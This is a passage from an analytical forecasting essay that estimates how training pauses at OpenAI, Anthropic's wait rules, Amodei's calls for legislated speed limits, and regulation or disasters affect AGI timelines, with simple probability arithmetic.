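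Several lists had included this kind of event, always as a delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 10% chance that delay caused by AI itself would derail AGI, and team 344 in the tournament mentioned deliberate limits on progress. The real incidents were milder than the one that leads to the vote in *AI 2027*, but events happened in a similar order.

The effect on AGI dates must be small. A pause that stops all work delays AGI by about its own length, because developers resume where they left off. Even if the whole industry had stopped for the 25 days of OpenAI's two pauses, a forecast that rises by two points a year would have fallen by only 0.14 points. The real effect is smaller, since competitors carried on and OpenAI's engineers could do other work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also continued its smaller-scale research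 during the delay and has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety.

A company that worked at 1.9 times its old pace for a year would gain about eleven months, and even at 1.4 times it would gain about five. If those measurements also hold for the work AGI requires, the built-in speed-up at Anthropic is several times larger than the six-week delay.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. This delays progress by less than 14 days because researchers can still use the previous model. If each new model makes research 10% faster than the last, each wait delays progress by a little over one day, or about five days a year with four such models. The rule would delay progress much more if a new model could do most research on its own, which is the case Amodei wants to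 guard against.

Outsiders can't verify the delay either. A critic writing in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk on 26 October, and it released new products on 9 November. The critic accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also notes that Amodei said Anthropic had held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026 and had probably lost a good part of its lead. That delay was longer than any of the training pauses, but holding back a release slows customers more than research, since Anthropic's own staff could keep using the model.

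The pauses give forecasters some evidence about how likely such events are. Before 2026, forecasters could only guess whether a leading company would halt its main training after an incident. OpenAI has now done it twice, so a forecaster who gave such events a very low chance should raise it. It is much harder to say whether a worse incident would lead to a pause of months or years, and only a long pause would matter to a forecast for 2043.

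### Calls to slow down, and the law

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called on developers to improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. A public letter in the summer had already asked people to prepare for such a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei asked for American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside each company, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

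The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to build the next one. On the same assumptions as before, this would slow progress by about 22 to 33 days a year. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit, on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become. That limit would apply after AGI, so it would hardly change when AGI arrives.

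Calls for a slowdown have had no visible effect on dates so far. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Competition is the likely reason. UNN links the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 days to investors' demand for new models.

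Binding law has done little to change the pace either. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they train. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that such frameworks restrain anyone, and notes that Anthropic wrote one for the law while keeping its own separate policy. The exception is American export controls, which slow Chinese developers but not the leaders.

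Every list that mentions regulation treats it as a delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave it a 30% chance of derailing AGI by 2043. Four more years of evidence can't tell us much about that estimate, because the laws that would matter most are still proposals. But a law could also speed AI up. Politicians are arguing over whether a federal law should stop states from making their own rules. If Congress overrode strict state laws without passing anything as strict, developers would face fewer limits, and a list that counts only new restrictions would miss the change.

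### What four years can test

Of the six external factors in the tournament's summary, only deliberate slowdowns have clearly affected leading developers since 2022, and only briefly. The one accelerating factor, an arms race that follows a war, hasn't brought AGI visibly closer. The commercial boom, which wasn't one of the six, sped AI up more than any of them slowed it down. This is evidence that the lists had gaps on the accelerating side, but not that the superforecasters' dates are wrong, because most of those dates are decades away.

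The record since 2022 also doesn't show that accelerating events are common. It contains one large candidate, which on one reading was just a continuation of the trend. Recent spending trends already include it, and forecasters can't use the last four years to estimate how likely another boom or a state programme is.

The record is even less informative about disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a war over 20 years, which is about 10% over four years if the risk is constant. A pandemic like that of 1918, at 1% a year, has about a 4% chance in four years, and a depression, at 0.5% a year, about 2%. If all three estimates are right and the risks are independent, the chance that four years pass without any of them is

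0.90 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 85%

Suppose someone in 2022 gave equal odds to these estimates and to the view that such disasters never happen. After four years without one, she should give the second view only a 54% chance, since the estimates imply an 85% chance of four such years and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.54. Even 20 years without a war, a pandemic on that scale or a depression would be weak evidence against the estimates, because they imply a 44% chance of that happening.
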